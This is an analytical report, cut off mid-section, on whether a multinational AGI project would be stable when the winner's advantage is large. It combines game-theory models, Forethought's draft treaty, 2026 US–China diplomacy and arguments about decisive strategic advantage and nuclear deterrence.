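# Winner-take-all payoffs and the stability of a joint AGI project

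## What is a joint AGI project, and what would it mean to leave one?

A joint AGI project is a program in which several governments fund and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and accept limits on rival programs of their own. AGI is an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. A joint project appeals to researchers who worry about a race between states. States in a race may skimp on safety to finish first, and the winner may gain power over everyone else. If the likely racers build one system together, they have less reason to hurry, and none of them owns the result alone.

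A sovereign state can leave nearly any agreement, so the project lasts only as long as its members want it to. Each member has to weigh what the project offers against its outside option, which is what it expects to get if it leaves and runs a solo program. Exit means leaving in order to race alone. A member can exit openly, by giving formal notice of withdrawal, or secretly, for example by keeping its seat on the board while a laboratory at home trains a competing system.

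A racer's potential gain depends on the winner's advantage (W), the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's. If the winner's payoff is 1, the loser gets 1 when W = 0, 0.7 when W = 0.3, and nothing when W = 1. Electricity was probably near the low end, since countries that adopted it late still lit their cities. People disagree sharply over where AGI would fall.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

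Most proposals for a joint project are general, but *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) is more specific and comes with a draft treaty. This note was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite-communications body that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The note is work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It sets a high bar for AGI, which must do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts can.

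The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan matters at least as much to that chain, but the author leaves it out to make China more likely to take part. China could join as an ordinary member; the author presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Companies could also buy in, but they would have no votes.

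Voting power is proportional to equity, as is each founder's investment. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 percent, an average of just under 2 percent each. Another 10 percent goes to countries "in good standing", which are those that don't train frontier models without the project's permission and don't attack any member. Later entrants can buy the remaining 23 percent.

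With 52 percent of the votes, the United States can win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the system, what constraints govern its values and when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and, in the note's summary, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty lacks that second condition. Without it, if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make the major decisions alone.

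In return for their stake, members give up the right to train frontier models (the most capable of their day) outside the project. The summary bans this outright, but the treaty text allows a member to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic steps in training) if the project approves and can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. A member with permission for large runs would keep much of the staff and machinery that a solo program needs, so this exception would make it easier to leave. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches and split-up model weights to guard against an American takeover.

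The United States is the member most able to build AGI alone, and most of the incentives Forethought lists are aimed at it. The benefits are shared costs, foreign talent, easier recruitment of Americans who might be reluctant to join a purely national project, priority access to advanced chips, and extra checks against any one actor gaining too much power. Other countries could also put pressure on the United States by withholding chips and the machines that make them, or by selling to China instead. They could bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or start a rival program. The most extreme options are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

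The author concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today, but argues that governments which believed AGI was close would fear total disempowerment and behave quite differently, and that the project requires so little of Washington that the threats might not need to be very credible. The author also judges a joint project more likely if Washington expects an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress in AI, than if it sees AI as a technology like electricity. But a Washington that expects an explosion may also see the most to gain from winning alone. The same belief can raise the value of both staying and leaving, and the author does not work out which effect is larger.

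The argument is simpler for the smaller founders. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, they would have little control over it and little claim on its benefits.

The draft treaty contains no procedure for withdrawal, but a country that trained a large model without permission would lose its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade. Enforcing these penalties is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, and the United States holds 52 percent. As long as it kept its seat, the United States could block penalties against itself, so they would bind only the other founders, even though the United States is the founder best placed to run a secret program.

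The newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says its author has grown more hesitant about the whole idea. One reason is that the author suspects AI-driven progress in software will be more muted than in the explosion scenario. Another is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

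Other designs would have different members. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, though Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. An "Airbus for AGI" would unite democracies other than the United States in a competing program, much as France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom built Airbus to challenge Boeing. An "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, and a "CERN for AI safety" would do safety research. Leaving either of these last two would not mean leaving a joint AGI project.

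### Internal stability

Economists who study coalitions have a test for whether an agreement holds together. They developed it for price-fixing cartels and later applied it to environmental treaties. A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the others stay. In symbols, let S be the set of members, V_i(S) what member i gets inside, and O_i(S∖{i}) what it gets outside while the rest carry on without it. The coalition is internally stable if

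V_i(S) ≥ O_i(S∖{i}) for every member i.

If this fails for even one member, the coalition breaks, however well the arrangement suits the average member and however much the group as a whole would lose. The test covers only single departures, not two members leaving together to form a rival pair. "The others stay" means that they remain members, though they may change what they do after someone leaves.

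A climate agreement shows how the test works. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 3.5, and each cut gives a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A country that leaves and stops cutting still benefits from the other nine cuts and bears no cost, so it gets 9. The full agreement therefore fails the test, even though every country prefers it to no agreement.

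An agreement among only four of the countries passes the test. Each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining three would lose by carrying on (3 − 3.5 = −0.5), so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. Members stay because leaving would end the agreement.

A state that leaves a climate agreement is a free rider. It wants the agreement to succeed because it benefits from the others' emissions cuts, and its gain is certain as long as they keep cutting. A state that leaves an AGI project in order to race wants to beat the project. It saves nothing, since it now has to pay for a whole program by itself, but it gets a chance at a prize that it need not share. Because it may also lose the race, its outside option is a gamble whose value depends on how likely it is to win and how badly losers fare.

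Because the prize is exclusive, the project can also punish a member that leaves by refusing it access to AGI, though only if the project wins. Climate treaties lack this sanction, since nobody can keep a stable climate from a country that refuses to help pay for it.

Some free riding is still possible. Under the Forethought treaty, a country could leave, train nothing, and still collect its part of the 10 percent of equity set aside for countries in good standing. If about 190 countries qualified, Germany's part would be less than 0.1 percent of the equity, compared with the roughly 2 percent it could buy as a founder. Safety is the larger free benefit. If the joint project averted a loss of control, an outcome in which humans cannot correct or stop an advanced AI system, every country would benefit, member or not. So a small state may be tempted to stop paying and let others do the careful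 work, while a large one may be tempted to race, and a remedy for the first temptation may not address the second.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No group of governments appears to be building AGI jointly. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a venture in "sovereign AI research". *Intelligence artificielle*, by the Lebanese news site Libnanews, reports that the founders expect the first phase to mobilise more than a billion euros, including 800 million from private partners over five years, partly in kind. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of GPU time a year.

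EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and Libnanews reports no promise by the seven to give up their own programs. The project is also modest in scale. A full year of that GPU time, on Nvidia's H100 processors at about 40 percent of peak speed, would amount to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, roughly a seventh of the level at which Forethought's treaty would start to require permission.

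Two larger groupings formed or grew in 2026 without any plan to build AGI together. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed up in July to the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a forum for cooperation and governance. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November on protecting the supply chains behind AI, with joint action against theft and smuggling. Four of the nine partners (the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia) are also on Forethought's list of founders.

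The United States and China are the two states whose race a joint project would most need to prevent, but they have done very little together beyond talking about safety. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. VOA reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November.

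Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could support. In remarks carried by VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Bessent added that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to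 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips.

Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he vowed to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that would put half of a joint project's computing power in other countries. The next Trump–Xi meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

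## When does leaving pay more than staying?

The internal-stability test requires measuring the value of a member's outside option and of its place in the project on the same scale. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, compared what the United States and China would each expect from keeping to an AI agreement and from defecting. The formula below makes the same comparison for members of a joint AGI project. It is an illustration rather than an established result, and its round numbers are not forecasts.

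### Building the formula

The payoff scale comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), an early model of an AI race. A team gets 1 if it builds AI safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds AI safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replaced enmity with the winner's advantage W and added a penalty C for losing control, so the payoff from a disaster is −C. Setting C = 0 therefore makes a disaster exactly as bad as losing a winner-take-all race, where the loser also gets 0. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, because the collapse of civilisation could outweigh anything a state might gain by winning.

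Suppose a member leaves and races. With probability p it wins and gets 1, and otherwise it loses and gets 1−W. If nothing goes wrong, it can expect p + (1−p)(1−W), which simplifies to 1−(1−p)W. Something may go wrong, though. If the race ends in disaster with probability d_R, the member gets its expected payoff with probability 1−d_R and suffers C with probability d_R. It also pays k, the extra cost of running a program alone. So leaving is worth

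(1−d_R)[1−(1−p)W] − d_R·C − k.

Apart from k, this is what Roussel and colleagues' model gives a state when both sides race with equal care.

A member that stays gets its project stake b, net of what it pays in, if the joint project succeeds safely. If the joint project ends in disaster with probability d_J, staying is worth (1−d_J)·b − d_J·C. Leaving pays more when

(1−d_R)[1−(1−p)W] − d_R·C − k > (1−d_J)·b − d_J·C.

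The p in this inequality is the member's chance of winning after the others have reacted. A state that would be well ahead if its partners carried on as before may be only slightly ahead once they start racing too. This is one reason to leave secretly, since partners who don't know about a rival program won't speed up to beat it.

### A two-member example

If a front-runner and a laggard raced each other, the winner would get 1 and the loser 1−W, for a total of 2−W. If they instead form a joint project that produces the same total and splits it equally, each member's stake is b = 1−W/2.

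Let the front-runner's chance of winning alone be p = 0.7, setting aside how resources determine that chance, and let a solo program cost k = 0.05. Let the risk be d_R = 0.15 for the race, as Roussel and colleagues assume for a state that races, and d_J = 0.05 for the joint project, which is above zero because a careful project would still be building AGI.

With W = 1 and C = 0, the front-runner compares

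- leaving: 0.85 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.545
- staying: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

and leaves. The laggard, whose chance is 0.3, would get 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.205 from a race, so it would much rather stay. Its preference can't save the project. The breakup gives the front-runner 0.07 more and the laggard 0.27 less.

The front-runner is better off after the breakup, even though its former partner is now racing against it, so explaining that races are wasteful would not change its mind. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

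Now lower the winner's advantage to W = 0.4. A loser would get 0.6, and an equal stake in the project rises to 0.8. The front-runner compares

- leaving: 0.85 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) − 0.05 = 0.698
- staying: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.760

and stays. The switch comes at W ≈ 0.68.

A higher C can also keep the front-runner in the project. At W = 1 and C = 0, leaving is worth 0.07 more than staying. Each unit of C lowers the value of leaving by 0.15 and the value of staying by 0.05, which narrows the gap by 0.10, so the two options are equal at C = 0.7.

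### Changing one term at a time

The table starts from the case with W = 1 and C = 0, in which the front-runner leaves because its payoff is 0.07 higher than if it stayed. Each row changes one term and keeps the others fixed, except that b changes with W under the equal split.

| Term | Value in the example | The front-runner leaves if |
|---|---|---|
| Solo win probability, p | 0.70 | p is above 0.62 |
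| Winner's advantage, W | 1 | W is above 0.68 |
| Cost of a solo program, k | 0.05 | k is below 0.12 |
| Project stake, b | 0.50 | b is below 0.57 |
| Disaster risk in a race, d_R | 0.15 | d_R is below 0.25 |
| Disaster risk in the project, d_J | 0.05 | always |
| Cost of losing control, C | 0 | C is below 0.7 |

The row for d_J is the exception, because even a perfectly safe joint project would be worth only 0.5 to the front-runner, less than the 0.545 it expects from leaving. When a disaster is no worse than defeat, making the project safer can't make up for a stake this small.

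A slightly larger stake may not be enough either. If payoffs were proportional to equity, the 52 percent that Forethought's plan gives the United States would be worth 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.494 here, still less than leaving. But a stake also includes votes, access to the system and a say over the system's values, and a member might care about these much more than its share of the profits.

Anything that lowers the payoff from leaving works like a rise in k. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) added an exit cost to a model of climate treaties and found that it can produce a larger stable coalition. In the example, an exit cost of just over 0.07 would keep the front-runner in the project.

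#### The winner's advantage

A larger W lowers the loser's payoff, while the winner's stays at 1. A member that leaves may turn out to be the loser, so a larger W doesn't always make leaving more attractive.

Without disasters or solo costs, leaving is worth 1−(1−p)W and an equal stake is worth 1−W/2, so leaving is better by (p − ½)W. This difference is 0.2W for the front-runner and −0.2W for the laggard, so a larger winner's advantage, W, gives the front-runner more reason to leave and the laggard more reason to stay. An unequal stake changes the ½. If a member's stake is worth as much as a 60 percent chance of winning, a larger W gives the member more reason to leave only if its actual chance is above 60 percent.

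Including the disaster risks again lowers the dividing line for an equal split from 0.5 to about 0.44. A race is less likely than the project to end safely, so cutting what losers receive reduces the race's expected value by less. But a member with a chance of winning between 0.44 and 0.62 would still stay at every value of W.

All this assumes that b falls as W rises. It would if the members were dividing something like military supremacy, where one can gain only if the other loses. But both members can make full use of new medicines. If the project's benefits were mostly of that kind and b stayed at 0.8 even with W = 1, staying would be worth 0.76 and leaving 0.545. A larger W would then only weaken the case for leaving.

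Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derived a similar test for two identical countries that choose between a cautious and an accelerated program. If one accelerates alone, its chance of arriving first rises above one half, and its expected gain is that increase multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's payoffs. Acceleration also harms both countries. When the gain is larger than the harm, both countries accelerate and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is larger, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because once one country has accelerated, the other can't avoid the harm by holding back. A joint project whose members all pass the stability test could therefore still fail if each expected the others to leave.

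#### The cost of losing control

Collecting the C terms on one side gives

(1−d_R)[1−(1−p)W] − k − (1−d_J)·b > (d_R − d_J)·C.

C matters only through the difference between the two risks. If leaving doesn't make a disaster more likely, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". In Tan's model, two states decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. A failure ruins both and is equally likely whoever deploys, so the expected loss from ruin is the same in both payoffs and cancels when a state compares them.

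Suppose the front-runner believes that an outsider will race whether or not the front-runner leaves, so that both d_R and d_J are 0.15. With W = 1 and C = 5, leaving is worth −0.205 and staying −0.325. The front-runner expects a loss either way, but it leaves because it expects to lose more by staying. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region".

Tan's result is a warning for a joint project, though it need not apply to one. Tan compares two ways of racing, while a joint project offers an alternative to racing if it is safer than a race and the member believes that staying would prevent one. Both conditions can fail. A member that trusts its own engineers more than the project's might even think disaster is less likely in a race than in the project (d_R < d_J), in which case a higher cost of disaster, C, becomes a reason to leave. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and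 it would be largest for the states most worried about disaster.

### What the formula leaves out

With more than two sides, a leaver's prospects depend on what the remaining members do. Grabisch and colleagues describe the range of assumptions about this in work on climate treaties. An optimistic leaver expects the others to stay together, a pessimistic one expects the treaty to collapse, and a farsighted one works out who would follow it. Collapse hurts a country that leaves a climate treaty, but it could help one that leaves an AGI project, since the leaver would then face several small rivals instead of one large one. Game theorists model such cases with a partition function, in which a group's worth depends on how everyone outside it is grouped. In the terms of *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026), an AGI race would have "negative externalities", meaning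 that a group is worse off when outsiders merge.

Adding racers also lowers each one's chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each of n evenly matched teams a 1/n chance. Teams may also take more risks when they have more rivals. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If skill and corner-cutting matter about equally and enmity is at its maximum, the probability of disaster is 0.5 with two teams and 0.8 with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces that probability to zero. So d_R probably depends on W, although the formula treats them as independent. A larger winner's advantage could make racing more dangerous, which would offset some of the front-runner's added incentive to leave.

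The formula also describes a race with a single winner and a finish line. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state that loses might still build its own system. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) raises the possibility of a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody wins for good. It also notes that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If that held for AGI, W would be negative, and a member would want to come second. The size of W is disputed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would clearly gain a decisive strategic advantage.

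The model also gives each member only one choice, with a fixed value of p. A real member could wait a year and reconsider, and it might receive some benefits while it waited. When Abraham and colleagues let their two countries choose repeatedly, caution became easier to sustain if AGI was unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brought greater benefits in the meantime. A joint project that delivered useful products early could therefore keep members who would leave if AGI were the only reward.

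The formula also leaves out war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of racing: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of AI. The formula covers only being overtaken and losing control. In the example with W = 1 and C = 0, the front-runner would stay if leaving added only about 0.07 in expected losses from war.

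Concern for relative gains, by contrast, makes leaving more attractive. A state may care more about its lead over a rival than about how well it does itself. Suppose the front-runner cares only about its lead. With W = 0.4, an equal split gives it no lead, while a race gives it an expected lead of 0.85 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.136. This exceeds the 0.05 it would spend on its own program, so it would leave a project that it would otherwise have preferred. It would also ignore C, since a disaster that hits both sides equally doesn't change its lead.

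Finally, governments make these decisions, and their interests differ from their countries'. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American party that must win the next presidential election and may favour short-term policies that are bad for the country. With W = 1 and C = 1, the front-runner in the example should stay, by 0.425 to 0.395. If its leader expects to be out of office before a disaster could happen and gives C half its weight, leaving becomes the better choice, by 0.470 to 0.450.

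## Would the first state to build AGI take everything?

In the worked example, the front-runner leaves the joint project once W passes about 0.68. The argument that AGI exceeds this threshold depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". A winner with that much power would decide how much the losing states kept.

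The losers might still fare well, because Bostrom's definition concerns what the winner could do, and a winner might hold back. Canada would probably expect better treatment from a victorious United States than China would, so W can differ between losers even when the winner's lead is the same.

### From a lead of months to domination

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for a W near 1 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research even faster. The first state to start this intelligence explosion would have the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and engineers. It would put them to work on weapons and robot factories and overpower its rivals before they could catch up.

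A lead can grow in this way even if the laggard stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the laggard trails by six months. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the laggard. But if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, the leader is twice as capable after 18 months and almost nine times as capable after a little over 23 months. The doublings can't keep getting shorter forever, but they only need to keep shortening until the gap is decisive.

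Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in. The American-led coalition, with a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be just as decisive, because superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

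The comparison leaves out two difficulties. The coalition already had stealth aircraft, guided bombs and crews trained to use them, whereas a state that had just pulled ahead in AI would at first have only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the new weapons quickly and that the leading state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

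### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that an intelligence explosion is "arguably" in its early stages, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite a 2026 benchmark that tests whether AI agents can automate post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable one.

This is evidence that AI helps with AI research. For an explosion, the help also has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 50 percent faster than the last. If each generation also takes 40 percent more work to build, the time between generations shrinks by about 7 percent each time and progress accelerates. If it takes 60 percent more work, the time grows by about 7 percent, even though AI is contributing more than ever. So we can't tell whether an explosion will happen just from the share of the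 work that AI does, and nobody has yet shown self-sustaining acceleration in AI research.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of 2,778 AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But this is a forecast about conditions nobody has observed.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns from extra computing power and data, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They concede that AI-designed algorithms might get around this limit, if those improvements don't also have diminishing returns.

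Without an explosion, the case for a W near 1 is much weaker. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that gradual progress could be enough, but he later said the argument contained a big mistake. In a discussion of Bostrom's book under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took others by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI was exceptional.

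Christiano was considering small teams, and noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times more productive. A large state starts from a much stronger position. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of world output, so it would match all other countries combined if its output tripled and theirs stayed the same.

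### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would let a state dominate rivals one step behind. For example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that saw a large gap opening could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. The leader might also lose control of its own AI during an intelligence explosion and so have no advantage to use.

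A superintelligent system might help the leader defend itself against theft and sabotage, which is partly why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument is inconclusive. But the leader would need protection before it had such a system, and they doubt that AI companies will soon be secure enough to keep out determined states.

They express their doubts in a payoff table for two states. At first, a state gets 4 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they reduce the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

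That is true only in the strict sense. A state that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 in either case), and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so it has nothing to lose by racing. In the table, the winner's payoff is smaller but the loser still gets 0, although a loser that nobody can dominate should get more. If the loser got more than 1, holding back would be the better response to a rival that raced.

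### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that lost the AGI race from conquest. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on its army, its economy and its allies. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it can deter an American invasion because it can destroy cities without first defeating an army. A winner made enormously rich by AGI would face the same threat of retaliation if it tried to conquer a nuclear-armed loser. To escape that threat, it would need either a first strike that left almost nothing to retaliate with or a nearly perfect defence.

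Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling a bomb into the country or hiding one near a port.

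Aschenbrenner imagines AI countering these measures with sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon objects that if we can assume AGI has any power we like, no defence can ever be good enough and there is nothing left to discuss. He suggests some limits on what AGI could do. For example, if a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice, because it lacks the information.

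Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. On their view, people who speculate whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive. But a leader who ordered a first strike would be risking whole cities on a plan that had to work the first time, and might not dare to do so based on an AI system's forecast that nobody could check. Fearon's argument is weaker against manipulation, since he admits that he isn't sure what a state could do about an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of its weapons.

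Even if Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence protects only some of the losers. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. Most of the others depend on American protection, which would help them little if the United States won. Fearon also expects that early users of AGI might take territory a nuclear power did not consider vital.

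### From design to army

A new weapon has no military use until someone has built it and soldiers have learned to use it. Fearon stresses that this takes factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions, many made by people with conflicting interests. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces.

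Superintelligence might shorten the delay. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply rapidly and economies to grow by tens of percent a year. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, so the growth would start slowly.

Hacking would be quicker, since it needs no new weapons factories. Fearon concedes that a state able to secure its own networks while disabling an enemy's command systems could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least in the short run. Slow production is therefore a good reason to doubt that the leader could have a robot army within months, but it would not prevent a crippling cyberattack.

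### The size of the prize, its division and the time it takes

Debates about whether the winner takes everything tend to conflate how large the prize is, how unequally the winner and loser share it, and how long a leader needs to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. W measures only how unequally the prize is shared, so it can be low for a large prize, such as a vaccine that every country can buy, and near 1 for a small one, such as a disputed province.

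The size of the prize also matters, because the cost of a solo program is smaller relative to a larger prize. If every payoff except that cost doubled, k would fall from 0.05 to 0.025 on the report's scale. With C = 0, the front-runner would then leave the project at any W above 0.57, down from 0.68. A larger prize could therefore break up the project even if the split between winner and loser were no more unequal than before.

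Suppose AGI raises the leader's growth rate from 2 to 30 percent a year, and a rival makes the same jump two years later. The ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's grows by a factor of about 1.6 in those two years and then stays constant. If the leader instead uses the two years to stop its rival from ever making the jump, the ratio grows by a factor of more than 11 in ten years and keeps rising. Rapid growth therefore pushes W close to 1 only if the leader also keeps others from following, and theft or imitation could leave it less than two years to do so.

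### What leaders believe about W

A government deciding whether to leave a joint project can only use its own estimate of W. Mueller similarly thinks that, for attacks on AI programs, leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth.

A leader doesn't have to be certain of such a belief. Both sides of the formula are linear in W, so a leader who is unsure can use the average value of W. Suppose the front-runner's leader thinks W is either 1 or 0.3. With C = 0, the front-runner leaves if its leader puts the chance of W = 1 above about 55 percent. If W turns out to be 0.3, leaving will have reduced its expected payoff by 0.084.

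Aschenbrenner thinks an arms control agreement between the United States and China would fail. If both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind forever, and each would fear that the other was about to break out of the agreement. He would rather rely on an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead. But if a lead of months could bring complete dominance, the strongest member of that alliance would also be tempted to build AGI alone.

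American officials often talk as if W were high. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 his adviser David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't verify whether China was keeping to a slowdown and should not "hand the whole ball game to China".

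American policy has been less consistent. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions, although it tightened Chinese access to advanced chips again in November. A government convinced that the first state to build AGI would take everything would be unlikely to let its main rival buy chips that could help it get there first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called for more American open-source models to counter China's. Giving models away makes much more sense in a contest for users than in a race for sole possession of AGI.

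China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and China accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that others could use AI to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, and singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Chinese statements that the Associated Press reported, no official claimed that the first state to build AGI would take everything.

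These statements may not reveal what Chinese leaders privately believe, and fearing an American monopoly is close to believing that W is high. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously racing, at least in public, but worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. If China started racing from outside the joint project, the members would face a race even if none of them left.

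## How does a more decisive contest change who wants to leave?

The front-runner in the worked example had a 70 percent chance of winning alone, a figure chosen only for illustration. Economists model such probabilities with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources or effort into its chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict* (2006), a handbook chapter, compares these "technologies of conflict" to production functions, which relate inputs to output.

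### Tullock's formula and Hirshleifer's

The most common formula comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied rent-seeking, the money and effort that people spend to win favours such as a monopoly licence. If one side commits x and the other commits y, the first side wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

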